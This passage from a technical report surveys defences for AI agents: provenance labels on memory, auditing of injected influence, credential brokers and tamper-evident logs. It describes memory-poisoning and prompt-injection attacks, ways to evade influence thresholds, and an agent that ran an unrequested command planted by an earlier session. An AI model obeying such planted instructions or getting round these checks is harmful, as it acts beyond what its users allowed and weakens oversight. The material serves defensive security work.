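Labels on individual entries help, because a session that retrieves only trusted entries stays trusted. Zou and colleagues propose such labels for every item in memory, and SPA has them too. The store must save each label with its text and return both. But once a session has retrieved an untrusted entry, whatever it writes takes the combined label of everything it has read, so the restriction spreads to any session that retrieves what it wrote.

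The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect and don't come from an experiment. Suppose a store holds 200 entries, 10 of them untrusted, and each session retrieves 8 at random. The chance of retrieving at least one untrusted entry is

1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × … × 183/193) ≈ 0.34

About 34 per cent of sessions become untrusted, although only 5 per cent of the entries are. Now suppose that each session writes back one summary with the combined label, and nothing else is added to the store. The average outcome would be roughly this:

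| Sessions so far | Untrusted entries | Chance that the next session becomes untrusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 34% |
| 50 | 15% | 70% |
| 100 | 25% | 90% |
| 200 | 45% | 99% |

If p is the untrusted share of the store, a new summary is untrusted with a probability of about 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is greater than p unless p is 0 or 1, so the share keeps rising. This happens without further action by an attacker, even if all ten original entries were honest bug reports. After 200 sessions, the agent could hardly ever edit code.

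Real searches return related entries rather than random ones, so untrusted notes about public issues might not turn up in most other work, which would slow the spread. But an attacker could write an issue that matches the questions employees ask most often.

### Signed ancestry

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, is designed to limit this loss by recording where each memory came from. When the agent saves an entry, the system stores its text and writer, a trust level, and a list of *parents*, the earlier entries that may have influenced it. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strong its influence was. A signature covers the whole record, so an attacker can't change a label in the store without detection.

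Trust levels run from 0 for trusted data to 3 for outside data. A new entry c takes the worst level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max trust(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

If every link between an untrusted entry and a later one has a weight above τ, the later entry stays untrusted, however many sessions separate them. Ouyang and Hou prove this by following the chain one link at a time. The proof is simple, but it depends on weights that are hard to get right.

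The cautious choice is to give every parent a weight of 1, which amounts to using the combined label. MemLineage can instead use a second model to estimate each parent's influence. This avoids some unnecessary restrictions, but a label can be lost along a chain of summaries. For example, if the estimated weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22 and the threshold is 0.3, the first four links preserve the label and the fifth drops it. A higher threshold would drop the label sooner, even though it may sound stricter.

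If no parent passes the threshold, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative because it doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor, but for security it is permissive. In their tests, one attack succeeded when the agent failed to record the untrusted parent, and another when the parent's estimated weight was 0.2 and the threshold was 0.3. Stricter settings blocked both attacks, but the rule against entries without parents also blocked an email the user directly asked the agent to remember.

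The system can miss a parent in ordinary use as well. By default, it records only the results of the latest retrieval as the parents of the next entry. If Alex's agent retrieves a note about the issue, then retrieves something else and writes a summary, the first note may still be in the context without being recorded as a parent. A cautious version would have to record everything in the context as a parent.

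Before a sensitive tool call, MemLineage checks the memory entries that the call's arguments refer to and applies rules about which sources may supply each argument. For example, the recipient of a payment may come from a trusted bill but not from a stranger's note. If the agent proposes the stranger's account number, the system can replace it with the right one when a trusted bill contains it. In the 13 mixed cases, the system used these rules to block every value that came from the attacker and still completed 9 of the actions. However, this kind of check might miss a note that prompts a call without supplying any of its arguments.

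The main experiment used a scripted agent and three attacks, with every parent given a weight of 1:

| Attack | Signatures only | MemLineage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider's entry that a chosen phrase brings up later | blocked | blocked |
| A false record saved under the agent's own name | succeeded | blocked |
| An untrusted text that the agent summarised and saved | succeeded | blocked |

MemLineage also allowed all four harmless tasks in a companion test. The agent's behavior was fixed in advance, so these results show that the mechanism works as designed but provide little evidence of how often attacks succeed in practice.

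The researchers then tested MemLineage with GPT-5.3 Codex on six AgentDojo cases, each pairing a banking task with an attack. Without a defence, one attack succeeded and the agent completed two of the six tasks. With MemLineage, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed four tasks when the system refused bad calls, or five when it replaced bad values. When the researchers set up the agent to trust instructions in tool results, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. These runs tested the check before each tool call rather than long-term memory. The trusted replacement values came from the benchmark's correct answers, so a company would need another reliable source for them.

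MemLineage takes about 0.2 milliseconds to save an entry and 0.7 to check eight retrieved ones, far less than a model call. Using a second model to estimate influence would add a model call for every entry saved. MemLineage deals only with trust and leaves confidentiality to other defences, so a note containing a password would need a separate label listing who may read it.

### Estimating influence after the fact

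Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint also estimates influence, but it reads the log after the agent has finished and can't block an action. It saves the origin of each piece of data with the memory entry and restores it when a later session retrieves the entry. When the agent then makes a sensitive call, NeuroTaint looks for evidence that an untrusted source affected it:

1. It checks whether the call contains a unique marker that it attached to the source, or some of the source's wording.
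2. It compares the meaning of the call with the meaning of the whole source and of smaller parts of it.
3. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the source.

The model outputs yes or no, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues state that this score is not a calibrated probability. An answer with a score of 0.9 may therefore be wrong more than one time in ten.

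The NeuroTaint team tested it on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted data was meant to reach or influence a sensitive call. Each scenario ran five times with GPT-4.1 mini, and the majority result counted. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased several times. On Mem0, a framework built around persistent memory, it missed 3 of 10 real flows.

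A baseline version of FIDES missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms on the same scenarios. Many of the false alarms came from treating any path between an untrusted source and a sensitive call as a flow. That is an error in an audit, but it is reasonable for a broker that has to stop an attack before anyone knows what influenced the model. The misses matter more for memory, because the baseline had no record of earlier sessions.

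An auditor that finds 187 of 200 flows would be useful to Alex's company after an incident, especially because the check adds only 0.25 seconds per run and the user doesn't have to wait for it. The same error rate would be too high if the company used the auditor to remove labels. An attacker could keep rewording an issue until its estimated influence fell below the threshold, and the experiment didn't include such an attacker.

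An agent's memory can include files as well as notes in a database. Coding agents often load an instruction file from the project at the start of each session, and an agent with a command line can write to that file without using the memory tool. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to files and network connections inside the Linux kernel. In one of its two case studies, a session planted an instruction in such a file, and a later session followed it by running a command that nobody had requested. AgentLoupe traced the command back to the first session.

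It slowed three ordinary coding tasks by 4.5 to 8 per cent. Like NeuroTaint, it only observes. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how many links it misses or wrongly adds, and they warn that labels could spread until almost everything appears connected.

### Planning without reading the memory

SPA avoids estimating influence by keeping stored text away from the model that makes the plan. It saves each result as a value, a label and a short description. The planning model writes the description before any tool runs, so an attacker who controls the result can't insert text into it. For a later request, the model receives only the descriptions and chooses which values the plan should retrieve. Software checks the labels in the entire plan before running any step. If the check fails, the task ends and the model can't revise the plan.

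In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday and has to pay it on Tuesday. A malicious instruction in the invoice can't change Tuesday's plan, because the planning model never reads it. The account number is still untrusted, so the label check rejects a plan that passes it to a payment tool. But the check would also stop the agent from paying a legitimate invoice.

To test this, the researchers divided each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests that share one memory. They planted the attacks at the start of each series and used GPT-5.4 nano for planning and for reading untrusted text. The figures are percentages, and the attack figures are based on 949 runs in each arrangement.

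| What the planning model sees | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored values | off | 65.9 | 66.8 | 0.6 |
| Descriptions only | off | 62.5 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| Descriptions only | on | 35.3 | 33.7 | 0.2 |

Hiding the stored values reduced performance by only 3.4 percentage points, while the label checks reduced it by another 27. The checks rejected about 45 per cent of runs, mostly because the task required the agent to act on outside data. When an earlier request had saved a result that a later plan needed, the plan still retrieved it in 89.9 per cent of cases.

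The table gives little evidence of how many attacks the labels prevent, because few attacks succeeded even without them. In two of the runs counted as successful attacks with the checks on, SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack only weakly tests delayed memory poisoning, since it mainly targets tool results in the current request. They call for attacks designed to wait in memory, which would test all these systems much better.

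They also suggest labelling separate fields of a result and setting different trust requirements for different arguments. Either change could recover some of the lost tasks. For example, a code-editing tool might accept an untrusted description of a change but require a trusted file name. Alex's company would then have to decide, for every argument of every tool, how much harm a false value could do.

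### Expiry, endorsement and separate stores

In the example with 200 entries, the agent gradually loses the ability to do sensitive work because nothing removes a restriction. Deleting every entry after the same fixed period would not fix this. New summaries are untrusted more often than the entries they replace, so the untrusted share would keep rising.

Each summary therefore has to expire no later than its first untrusted source to expire. Everything derived from the ten original entries would then be gone by the time the last one expired. This could lose useful information, because a summary that combines Alex's decision with a stranger's issue would expire when the issue does. The harness should save Alex's decision separately, before the issue enters the context.

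Letting only the label expire would be dangerous, because an attacker could wait for the false sentence about signature checks to become trusted. AgentLoupe offers time limits to reduce clutter in its records, which is acceptable in a tool for investigators but would be a mistake in a broker's rules.

Alex could instead review the note about signature checks and endorse it, which would mark it as trusted. However, a reviewer who faces dozens of short, plausible notes will probably approve some false ones. Those mistakes then spread because later summaries inherit the trusted label. The store should record who endorsed an entry, when and for what purpose, so that the company can withdraw the endorsement from the entry and everything derived from it.

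Replacing an untrusted claim with a fact from a trusted source is safer than marking the claim as trusted. For the note about signature checks, ordinary software could read the current build settings and save them as a new trusted entry, leaving the stranger's sentence untrusted. This works for facts that the company already records somewhere attackers can't write, but not for a customer's description of a new fault.

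A company can also keep separate stores, one for preferences and decisions written by people and one for the agent's own notes. A session that edits code would search only the first, so none of the ten untrusted entries could affect it. The agent would lose some useful knowledge, and employees might start copying notes from one store to the other without checking them.

The broker also has to protect the trusted store from the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the memory flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app as tampering with a trusted part of the system, because a store of the user's preferences should never have accepted a stranger's text. With separate stores, the broker would have to refuse any write from an untrusted context to the trusted store.

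### Deleted sources and changed readers

If the company discovers the false issue and deletes it, the weekly summary remains, along with any notes that later sessions based on it. A store that records each entry's parents, as MemLineage does, can find these descendants, and the company can delete them or have the agent rewrite them from the remaining sources. Without such records, someone would have to search for the claim in every wording the agent might have used.

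When a memory is deleted, MemLineage adds a notice to its log and keeps the log's fingerprint of the original entry, so an attacker can't quietly erase the evidence of a poisoned memory. A company that has to delete personal data still needs to remove the text itself from the store, the summaries and the backups.

Confidentiality labels can become outdated when access to the source documents changes. Suppose the agent summarises two private documents in March, when a contractor may read both. In April the company ends the contractor's access to one of them. If the summary's label contains a copy of the March reader list, the contractor can still receive the summary.

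The label could instead list the documents, and the broker could look up their current readers each time it retrieves the summary. Only people who can read all of the documents at that time could read the summary. This takes more work, because the list of sources grows with each new summary and the broker has to contact the services that hold them. If a source no longer exists, the safe choice is to withhold the summary, since there is no way to know who would still have access.

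The broker should also check which version of a document the agent read. If the company removes a password from a private document and then publishes the document, the current version has no restrictions, but a summary of the older version may still contain the password.

An agent can reveal private information even by deciding what to delete. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who asks an agent to clean up a page of genuine and invented records. If the agent refuses to delete the genuine ones, the outsider learns which they are. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, labels sensitive records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share data outside the agent's context. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, it reduced leakage from this attack to zero, compared with 34.7 per cent for a defence in which a language model looks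 for privacy violations. FlowSeal still uses a separate model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, and that model can make mistakes.

Memory systems also make copies that users don't see. To find related notes, many systems turn each note into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embedding needs the same label as the text, and the system has to delete both together. Before searching, the system should also exclude entries the user may not read. If it instead picks the best eight matches from a shared index and then removes the forbidden ones, the number of missing results reveals that related private entries exist.

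A *cache* saves earlier results for reuse. Suppose Alex asks a question that the agent answers from the private repository, and the cache stores the answer under the wording of the question. If someone outside the engineering team asks the same question, the cache could return the private answer without making a tool call that the broker could check. Cached answers therefore need labels, and the system has to check those labels before every reuse. When somebody deletes a source or changes who can read it, the cache must also discard or recheck the answers based on it.

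### No memory, or no trusted memory

Many companies could avoid most of this work by not letting the agent keep memories. Alex's agent can read the issues again next week, and the maintainers already record their decisions in the repository. Ouyang and Hou tested a simple version of this that withheld all stored memories. It blocked all three scripted attacks but also failed all four harmless tasks, because each depended on something the agent had saved. If work continues over several weeks without memories, users would have to repeat their instructions and the agent would have to repeat its research.

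A less drastic choice is to keep the memory but treat every entry as untrusted. The store then doesn't need to record ancestry, influence scores or endorsements. The agent can use its notes to answer questions or find its place in a long task, but it can't edit code or make a payment in a session that has recalled a note. This is as restrictive as the single session label that blocked all 13 mixed actions, except that Alex could confirm an individual action after seeing its exact details. Treating entries as untrusted doesn't protect secrets, so the store still needs to record who may read each entry.

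Alex's company should probably start by treating all of the agent's notes as untrusted, giving each employee a separate store, and keeping standing instructions in a file that only people can edit. Separate stores avoid many questions about who may read a note, although an employee can still lose access to a source after the agent has summarised it. Entry labels and ancestry become worthwhile once employees regularly need the agent to take sensitive actions based on its notes. Before relying on them, the company should plant a false statement in a test issue and check its label after each step, including compaction and a restart.

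## Where the broker runs and who operates it

The broker applies the labels, the limits on tokens and most of the rules that confine the agent. Anyone who takes over the broker at Alex's company can mark a stranger's issue as trusted, approve any payment and use every key the broker holds. The fourth premise is that attackers can't take over the broker. Whether that is true depends on which computer runs the broker, who administers that computer and how well they look after it.

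### Five places for a broker

A company can run the broker inside the harness, in a separate process on the agent's machine, on its own host, or in a vendor's cloud. It can also use a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the processor shields from the host computer. The table assumes that each option is set up correctly and that the agent has no other route to the services.

| Location | Who can read the secrets | Who can change the policy | What a compromised agent gains | What a compromised administrator or host gains |
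| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the harness | any code in the harness, and whoever runs it | the same code and people | every secret and control of the policy, once it can run code there | everything |
| Separate process, same machine | the broker and the machine's administrator | the machine's administrator | the calls that the policy allows, or everything if it gains administrator rights | everything |
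| Separate host run by the company | the broker and that host's administrators | the company's policy administrators | the calls that the policy allows, even if it takes over its own machine | everything the broker holds, if the attacker has the broker's host |
| Vendor's cloud | the vendor's software, and any vendor staff with access to it | the company's policy administrators and the vendor | the calls that the policy allows, or more if the separation between customers fails | control of the policy for a company administrator; possibly many customers' secrets for a vendor's host |
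| Confidential virtual machine | the broker | whoever holds the login for policy changes | the calls that the policy allows | control of the policy for an administrator; the host can stop the broker but not read its memory |

Moving the broker away from the agent protects well against a compromised agent, but much less against a dishonest administrator. Someone has to be able to change the broker's policy, and that person can have the broker use its keys on their behalf without reading them. A company can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve each policy change, wherever the broker runs.

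### Checks inside the harness

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects language models to chat services. The hardened version runs its checks in the same process as the assistant. Before any extension loads, enclawed replaces the functions JavaScript programs use to open network connections with versions that check each destination against a list. In strict mode, it locks the replacements in place and refuses extensions without a valid signature.

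These checks catch an ordinary extension that contacts the wrong server. They don't cover extensions that call the operating system directly or separate programs the assistant starts, so Metere tells organizations to add network controls in the kernel. Secrets are also hard to protect in JavaScript because a program can't erase text from memory, so a key can remain readable after its last use.

Tests during development found that a hostile extension could undo the network check and that code running after start-up could replace the list of trusted signers. Metere, who wrote both the defence and the tests, fixed these faults. The final version passes all 356 tests, 95 of which imitate attacks.

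### CapSeal, a broker on the agent's machine

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, move the broker into a separate process, which the harness reaches through a local socket. The agent never receives a key. It gets a *handle* for one narrow kind of action, and the broker does the rest:

1. The agent opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the socket, so another program can't simply claim to be the agent.
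2. The agent requests a handle, naming a credential and the limits it will accept, such as one type of request to one page of one service.
3. The broker checks the policy, which may call for a person's approval, and issues the handle.
4. The agent uses the handle. Each use carries a rising sequence number, a random value and the time, which lets the broker reject a copied or delayed request. The handle also expires and allows only a set number of calls.
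5. The broker checks the request against the limits, attaches the key, makes the call, removes any credentials from the response and records the event.

Limits on web requests can cover the structure of the message as well as its destination. For SSH, the usual way to run commands on another computer, the broker checks that it has reached the right machine and then runs the approved command itself. Many developers instead let a program use their SSH key through a forwarding socket. CapSeal forbids this because the agent could then log in wherever the key works, so existing workflows that rely on forwarding have to change.

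The trusted parts are the broker, its policy engine, the secret store, the log and the operating system. Jin and colleagues assume the attacker has no administrator rights on the machine, since an administrator could read the keys from the broker's memory or replace its program. A company should run the broker under a different user account from the agent, so the agent can't read keys from the broker's environment variables.

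The experiments compared CapSeal with two arrangements that gave the agent the key directly. When a prompt asked for the key to a web service, both of those arrangements leaked it every time, but CapSeal never did. None of the three arrangements leaked an SSH key or let the agent use a credential outside its limits, so the experiments don't show that CapSeal prevents either problem. All three completed every harmless task.

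CapSeal raised the median time for a web request from 0.16 to 0.31 milliseconds and for an SSH command from 7.47 to 7.68 milliseconds. The broker itself added little time, but a real call would take longer because both tests used local servers and the SSH figures exclude login time.

Jin and colleagues leave out three things that a larger company would need:

- **Federation across hosts.** If 200 developers each run CapSeal on a laptop, the company has 200 secret stores, and nothing in the design carries a withdrawn permission from one broker to the next.
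- **Isolation between tenants.** *Tenants* are customers or departments that share one installation. CapSeal doesn't aim to protect one tenant's secrets from another.
- **Hardware attestation.** *Attestation* is evidence, signed by the hardware, of which software a machine started with. Without it, a remote service can't tell a genuine broker from an altered copy.

The paper proposes moving the broker into protected hardware, but the prototype doesn't do so.

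### OpenShell and the company's own servers

NVIDIA's OpenShell applies policies to existing agents such as Claude Code. Abdollahi and colleagues describe its main parts. People create agents and supply policies and credentials through a central service, the *gateway*. For each agent, the gateway starts a *supervisor*, which checks outgoing connections and attaches credentials. The agent runs in a sandbox with a small process that intercepts its network calls and passes them to the supervisor. OpenShell calls this process the "broker", but the supervisor is the broker in this report's sense.

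NVIDIA has changed where the supervisor runs. Earlier in 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor inside each sandbox that started the agent as a restricted child process. An agent that broke those restrictions would have reached the component that was checking it. By October, NVIDIA described the supervisor as running outside the agent's workload and keeping the real credentials there. The agent has only placeholders, which the supervisor replaces with the real credentials in requests that pass its checks. For some common formats, the supervisor can allow a read and block a write through the same interface.

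How much protection this gives still depends on the operator. A typical setup runs the sandbox and the supervisor in two containers on one machine, so they share a kernel. The gateway can run on a developer's workstation or in a Kubernetes cluster that serves several teams. In a cluster, Alex's company could change policy for every agent in one place, but a cluster administrator could control both the agents and the gateway. The company gets the benefit of a separate host only if it also runs the gateway and supervisors on different machines from the agents, with different administrators.

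### A vendor's cloud and the Agent Access Model

A vendor can patch and monitor the broker for the company, but the company then has to trust the vendor with its keys. Benkovich and Valkov, who build Agyn for customers to run on their own clusters, consider it a drawback of Amazon's AgentCore and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents that customers can't host them. A small company with nobody on call at night might reasonably prefer a service that the vendor hosts.

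Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* sets out a reference architecture for Cloudflare, which sells network and security services. Before a task starts, an *access engine* sets an upper limit on what the agent may do by combining an approved task template with the user's and the agent's permissions. An *identity broker* issues a credential that expires no later than the end of the task. The harness then checks tool calls, and the network checks outgoing connections, so that a bug in one doesn't disable the other's checks.

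In this design, an agent also loses permissions as its task proceeds. Suppose Alex's agent asks for the private configuration file. The harness fetches the file but withholds it from the language model until every checking component has stopped using the old rules, cleared its cached decisions and confirmed the new ones. Under the new rules, the agent has no tool for posting public comments and no connection it could use to post them another way. If any component fails to confirm in time, the harness doesn't release the file. Nobody, including Alex, can restore the lost permissions during that task. Alex would have to start a new task to get them back.

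This is stricter than a label check, because the agent also can't post harmless comments. But it is easy to test, and nobody has to judge the text of a comment.

Both checks rely on the same *control plane*, the shared service that holds the task's policy and current state. Silverlock says it must *fail closed*, meaning it refuses any action it can't check. He doesn't define the messages between the components, so two products that follow the model may not work together. He leaves making the log tamper-evident to the storage system, and he considers agents that serve several people at once an unsolved problem. The model comes with no measurements. Silverlock suggests that a programmable network platform, which is what Cloudflare sells, could host the controls, but he doesn't discuss what the platform's staff could then read or change.

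### Airlock's two virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine addresses that last concern, because the processor stops the host's operating system and administrators from reading the virtual machine's memory. Running the agent and the supervisor in one such machine would protect both from the host, but an agent that took over the machine could then attack the supervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues' Airlock therefore gives each its own confidential virtual machine and adapts OpenShell to run across the two.

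The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk. It has one channel for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's machine through memory that the host can't read. Trusted firmware enforces the pairing between the two machines. An agent that takes control of its own kernel, even with help from the host's administrator, still has to send every file and network request to the supervisor.

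Before handing over credentials, the company can ask for attestation, a report that the hardware signs. The report contains a fingerprint of the software the supervisor's machine started with, identifies the agent's machine, and confirms the restrictions on both machines' channels. It can reveal that a program was replaced, but it can't show that the original program has no bugs or that nobody has broken into it since the machine started.

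The trusted parts are the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a Linux kernel. The host can still delay or stop both machines. The hardware also doesn't protect stored data by itself, so a malicious host could restore last month's disk and the old policy on it. The researchers have started to add a file system that detects such a swap.

To measure the cost, they ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine and then with Airlock.

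| Mean time per task | One machine | Airlock | Airlock with external log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 95.0 s |
| Local work only | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | – |

Local work took 33 per cent longer, but the whole task took only 7 per cent longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. The external log added another 4 per cent. These figures are approximate. No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale, so the researchers emulated them on a small development board. They support their security claims with an analysis of the design and report no test attacks on the prototype.

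If Alex's company already trusts the people who run its servers, a second ordinary host would provide most of this protection with far less new technology. Confidential virtual machines make more sense when the broker has to run on somebody else's hardware.

### Work left to the operator

Metere's paper includes an unusually direct list of what enclawed leaves to the organization that deploys it:

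- connect each session to a real user and that user's permissions;
- enforce the same rules in the operating system;
- control any transfer of data between zones of different trust;
- use an officially validated cryptographic module where regulations require one;
- keep keys in dedicated hardware;
- encrypt everything on disk, including saved sessions and memory that the system has written out to disk;
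- send logs to storage that nobody can overwrite;
- check how the program handles secrets in memory;
- tie each permitted extension to one signed version;
- find and fix old code that expects extensions that enclawed now blocks.

Metere's company also sells a commercial version. But most of the items would apply to any broker, and much of the work continues after installation.

**Tenants.** enclawed assumes one user in one organization, so it doesn't need to keep tenants apart. A shared broker must separate them in every table, cache and queue. In Benkovich and Valkov's platform, each running agent serves one user and one task and has its own network identity, which the platform deletes when the agent stops. The OpenShell gateway gives teams separate workspaces and permissions. A company could also encrypt each tenant's credentials under a different key, so that if a faulty database query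 returned them to another tenant's session, that session couldn't decrypt them.

Separate storage doesn't help when one agent serves a whole chat channel. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob isn't, and Bob asks the agent about a discussion that draws on them. The operator can run a separate agent for each person or limit the shared agent to what everyone in the channel is allowed to see. Either choice makes the agent less useful to the group.

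**Key rotation.** Operators replace keys regularly so that a stolen copy stops working. *Envelope encryption* makes this easier for a large store. The broker encrypts each credential with a separate data key, then encrypts the data keys with a master key. To replace the master key, it re-encrypts only the data keys. If an attacker may have seen the credentials, the operator also has to replace them at each service. When the operator replaces the key that signs approvals, services should accept both the old and new keys until the last approval signed with the old key expires. If the old key has been stolen, the operator has to make services reject it at once, even though some tasks will fail.

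**Policy updates.** Benkovich and Valkov keep each agent's tools, secrets and limits in files under version control, so colleagues can review a change and restore an earlier version. Changes take effect the next time the agent starts. OpenShell can change network rules and credentials while an agent is running, but a change to its file or process rules requires a new sandbox. An operator who withdraws access to a folder therefore has to end the sessions already using it.

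NVIDIA also offers a *policy prover*, which uses formal logic to check a proposed policy against a boundary set by the operator. It either proves that the policy stays within the boundary or gives an example of an action that falls outside it. The prover analyzes a model of the permissions, so it can't detect when a service does more than its model describes.

Rolling back a policy to fix a mistake can also restore permissions that the company has since withdrawn. If Dana's manager withdrew her right to make payments on Tuesday, restoring Monday's policy on Wednesday could give it back. The company should store withdrawn permissions separately from the policy and check them last, so that no rollback affects them.

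Activity records can help improve a policy, but attackers can influence them. Silverlock proposes software that looks for permissions nobody uses and refusals that keep interrupting real work. He warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and that an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. In his design, the software only recommends changes, a person decides whether to accept them, and accepted changes apply to future tasks.

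### Logs that the agent can't alter

After an incident, Alex needs to know what the agent did, and the model's own account is worth little because the attacker may have influenced it. The log has to come from the components that checked the actions. Many brokers make changes to it detectable with a *hash chain*. A hash function H turns data into a short fingerprint, and each record's fingerprint includes the one before it:

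hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record and hₙ its fingerprint. If an attacker edits an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that the next record used. But Metere acknowledges that deleting the last 20 records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. An attacker who controls the broker can also compute a whole new chain. Bugs can cause problems even without an attacker. In an early version of enclawed, two simultaneous writes could break the chain, and a line break inside a message could create what looked like a separate record.

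Copying the fingerprints to an independent system protects against deletion and replacement. Airlock sends its records to a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It sends file records every two seconds and adds a *heartbeat* record after ten seconds without activity, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a stopped log. Before the agent opens a new encrypted web connection, the supervisor waits until the service has stored the record. The wait averaged 259 milliseconds per connection, or 3.8 seconds over a typical task with about 15 connections.

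If an attacker later takes over the supervisor's machine, the earlier history survives except for the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. Nobody can trust the entries written after the break-in. Because new connections wait for the outside service, an outage of that service would stop them, including most calls to the language model.

The company also has to protect the log from its own staff. The log may contain customers' names, file paths and the subjects of private work. Silverlock recommends recording the operation, the resource and the decision without copying every prompt and response. The people who administer the broker should not be able to delete the log, because it may be needed as evidence of their own misconduct.

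### When the broker is down

A broker on every call makes each task depend on its availability. Suppose a task makes 50 calls and the broker is available for 99.9 per cent of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that the task meets none is

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951

About one task in twenty would fail or have to wait. For every call, the broker may itself need a policy service, a secret store and a log. If each of these three is available 99.9 per cent of the time and everything else never fails, the chance that a 50-call task finishes without a failure or wait falls to 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 86 per cent.

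In practice, failures tend to cluster. Availability of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, which could all come in a single outage that stops every task that needed the broker during it. An immediate retry helps with a brief network fault but not with an outage that long. A second broker helps more, provided it doesn't share the first one's database, network or faulty update.

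During an outage, a company can refuse all calls or let agents continue on cached decisions. Agents can continue only if the component that attaches credentials is still running but can't reach the one that decides whether to allow a call. CapSeal refuses a call if its external policy engine doesn't answer in time. NVIDIA says OpenShell's supervisor keeps using its last working configuration when it can't get a newer one.

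Refusing every request when the broker is unavailable protects data and money, but it lets an attacker who can overload the broker stop every agent in the company. Airlock's guarantees don't cover this attack. Limiting each agent's requests would at least prevent a single deceived agent from causing the overload. Continuing on cached decisions can fail in a worse way, because an attacker who can block messages from the gateway can keep an old policy in force, and the agent then goes on using permissions that the company has withdrawn. A maximum age for cached decisions, such as the five seconds in He and Yu's broker, limits the damage.

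A cached decision can be wrong even when it is recent. Suppose the broker approves a public comment while Alex's agent has read only public issues. Once the agent reads the private file, even a second later, the same comment tool is dangerous. The broker can reuse a cached decision only if it matches the exact action, the user, the policy version and the current label of the context.

Alex's company could therefore let agents keep reading public issues for a few minutes during an outage, but refuse calls that read private data, send messages, change records or make payments. This would keep some work going with little risk, although most tasks would eventually reach a call that has to wait.

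If the broker restarts and can't recover a running task's label, it should end the task or apply the strictest label. Restarting with an empty record would give an attacker a reason to crash the broker. A restart can also erase stored credentials. Agentgateway, which attaches credentials to agents' calls, uses a database by default that loses every user's tokens on a restart, so its developers tell production users to choose another.

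### The concentration of risk

A broker collects in one place the keys that were previously scattered across many machines. Posta, who works on agentgateway, explains in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that many services, including GitHub and Slack, won't exchange a company login for a short-lived token (Posta). Each user has to give consent in a browser, and the gateway then stores the resulting tokens in a database for later calls. He acknowledges that this creates "a high-value target." The theft of credentials through LiteLLM showed how much an attacker can get from software that holds many keys.

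One response is to divide the broker's duties. Posta, like Hartman, separates the policy decision from the delivery of credentials. Posta also describes a commercial version of the gateway in which the component that stores the encrypted tokens can't decrypt them alone. The master key stays in a separate key service, and another component has to authorize each decryption, so an attacker who copies the database gets nothing usable. An attacker who controls the running gateway can still collect tokens as users' calls need them, but that takes time and leaves records. CapSeal instead uses the same component to grant each handle, enforce its limits and record its use.

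Keeping the code small also helps, but the prototypes suggest that this has limits. Commey found eight flaws in a broker of about 3,000 lines, and Airlock's trusted part includes an operating system kernel with millions of lines.

The company can instead give each broker less authority. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose it replaces one broker with twenty, each holding a twentieth of the keys, and each broker has the same independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in during a year as the original. The chance of at least one break-in rises from 1 per cent to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The expected share of stolen keys stays at 1 per cent, but the chance of losing all the keys at once almost disappears.

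That benefit depends on the break-ins being independent. Twenty copies of the same program have the same bugs, and one administrator account that controls them all brings back the original risk. The extra brokers also need patches, keys and people to watch them, so most companies would do better with a few than with twenty.

Keeping the keys in a broker is still safer than returning them to the agents, because an agent reads strangers' text and can run code, while a broker accepts a limited set of requests and can run on a dedicated machine. Payments are a sensible first function to move to a separate broker. If that broker holds only the accounting credentials, a break-in at the code-hosting broker can't reach the company's money, and an outage of the payments broker doesn't stop Alex's agent from reading issues.

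## Labels, policies and approvals across real tools

The fifth premise is that the labels and policies are correct. Even a well-protected broker will enforce incorrect ones. If Alex's company labels its customer records as public, the broker will let the agent post them, and every proof about the broker will still hold. The best-documented attempt to satisfy this premise with real tools is Microsoft's work to bring FIDES, its research planner, into two products.

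### Two products with experimental checks

Agent Framework is Microsoft's kit for building agents. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Agent Framework Harness and Hosted Agents Reach General Availability* (2026), version 1.0 became generally available on 2 April 2026, and the framework's harness and a hosting service have since followed. Microsoft added the label checks to the core package in May, but only as an experimental feature for Python. Version 1.26.0, released on 13 November, added an optional function for labelling messages, which is also experimental, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A company can therefore build on a supported framework, but the part that enforces labels may still change.

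The checks run as *middleware*, code that the framework executes around every tool call:

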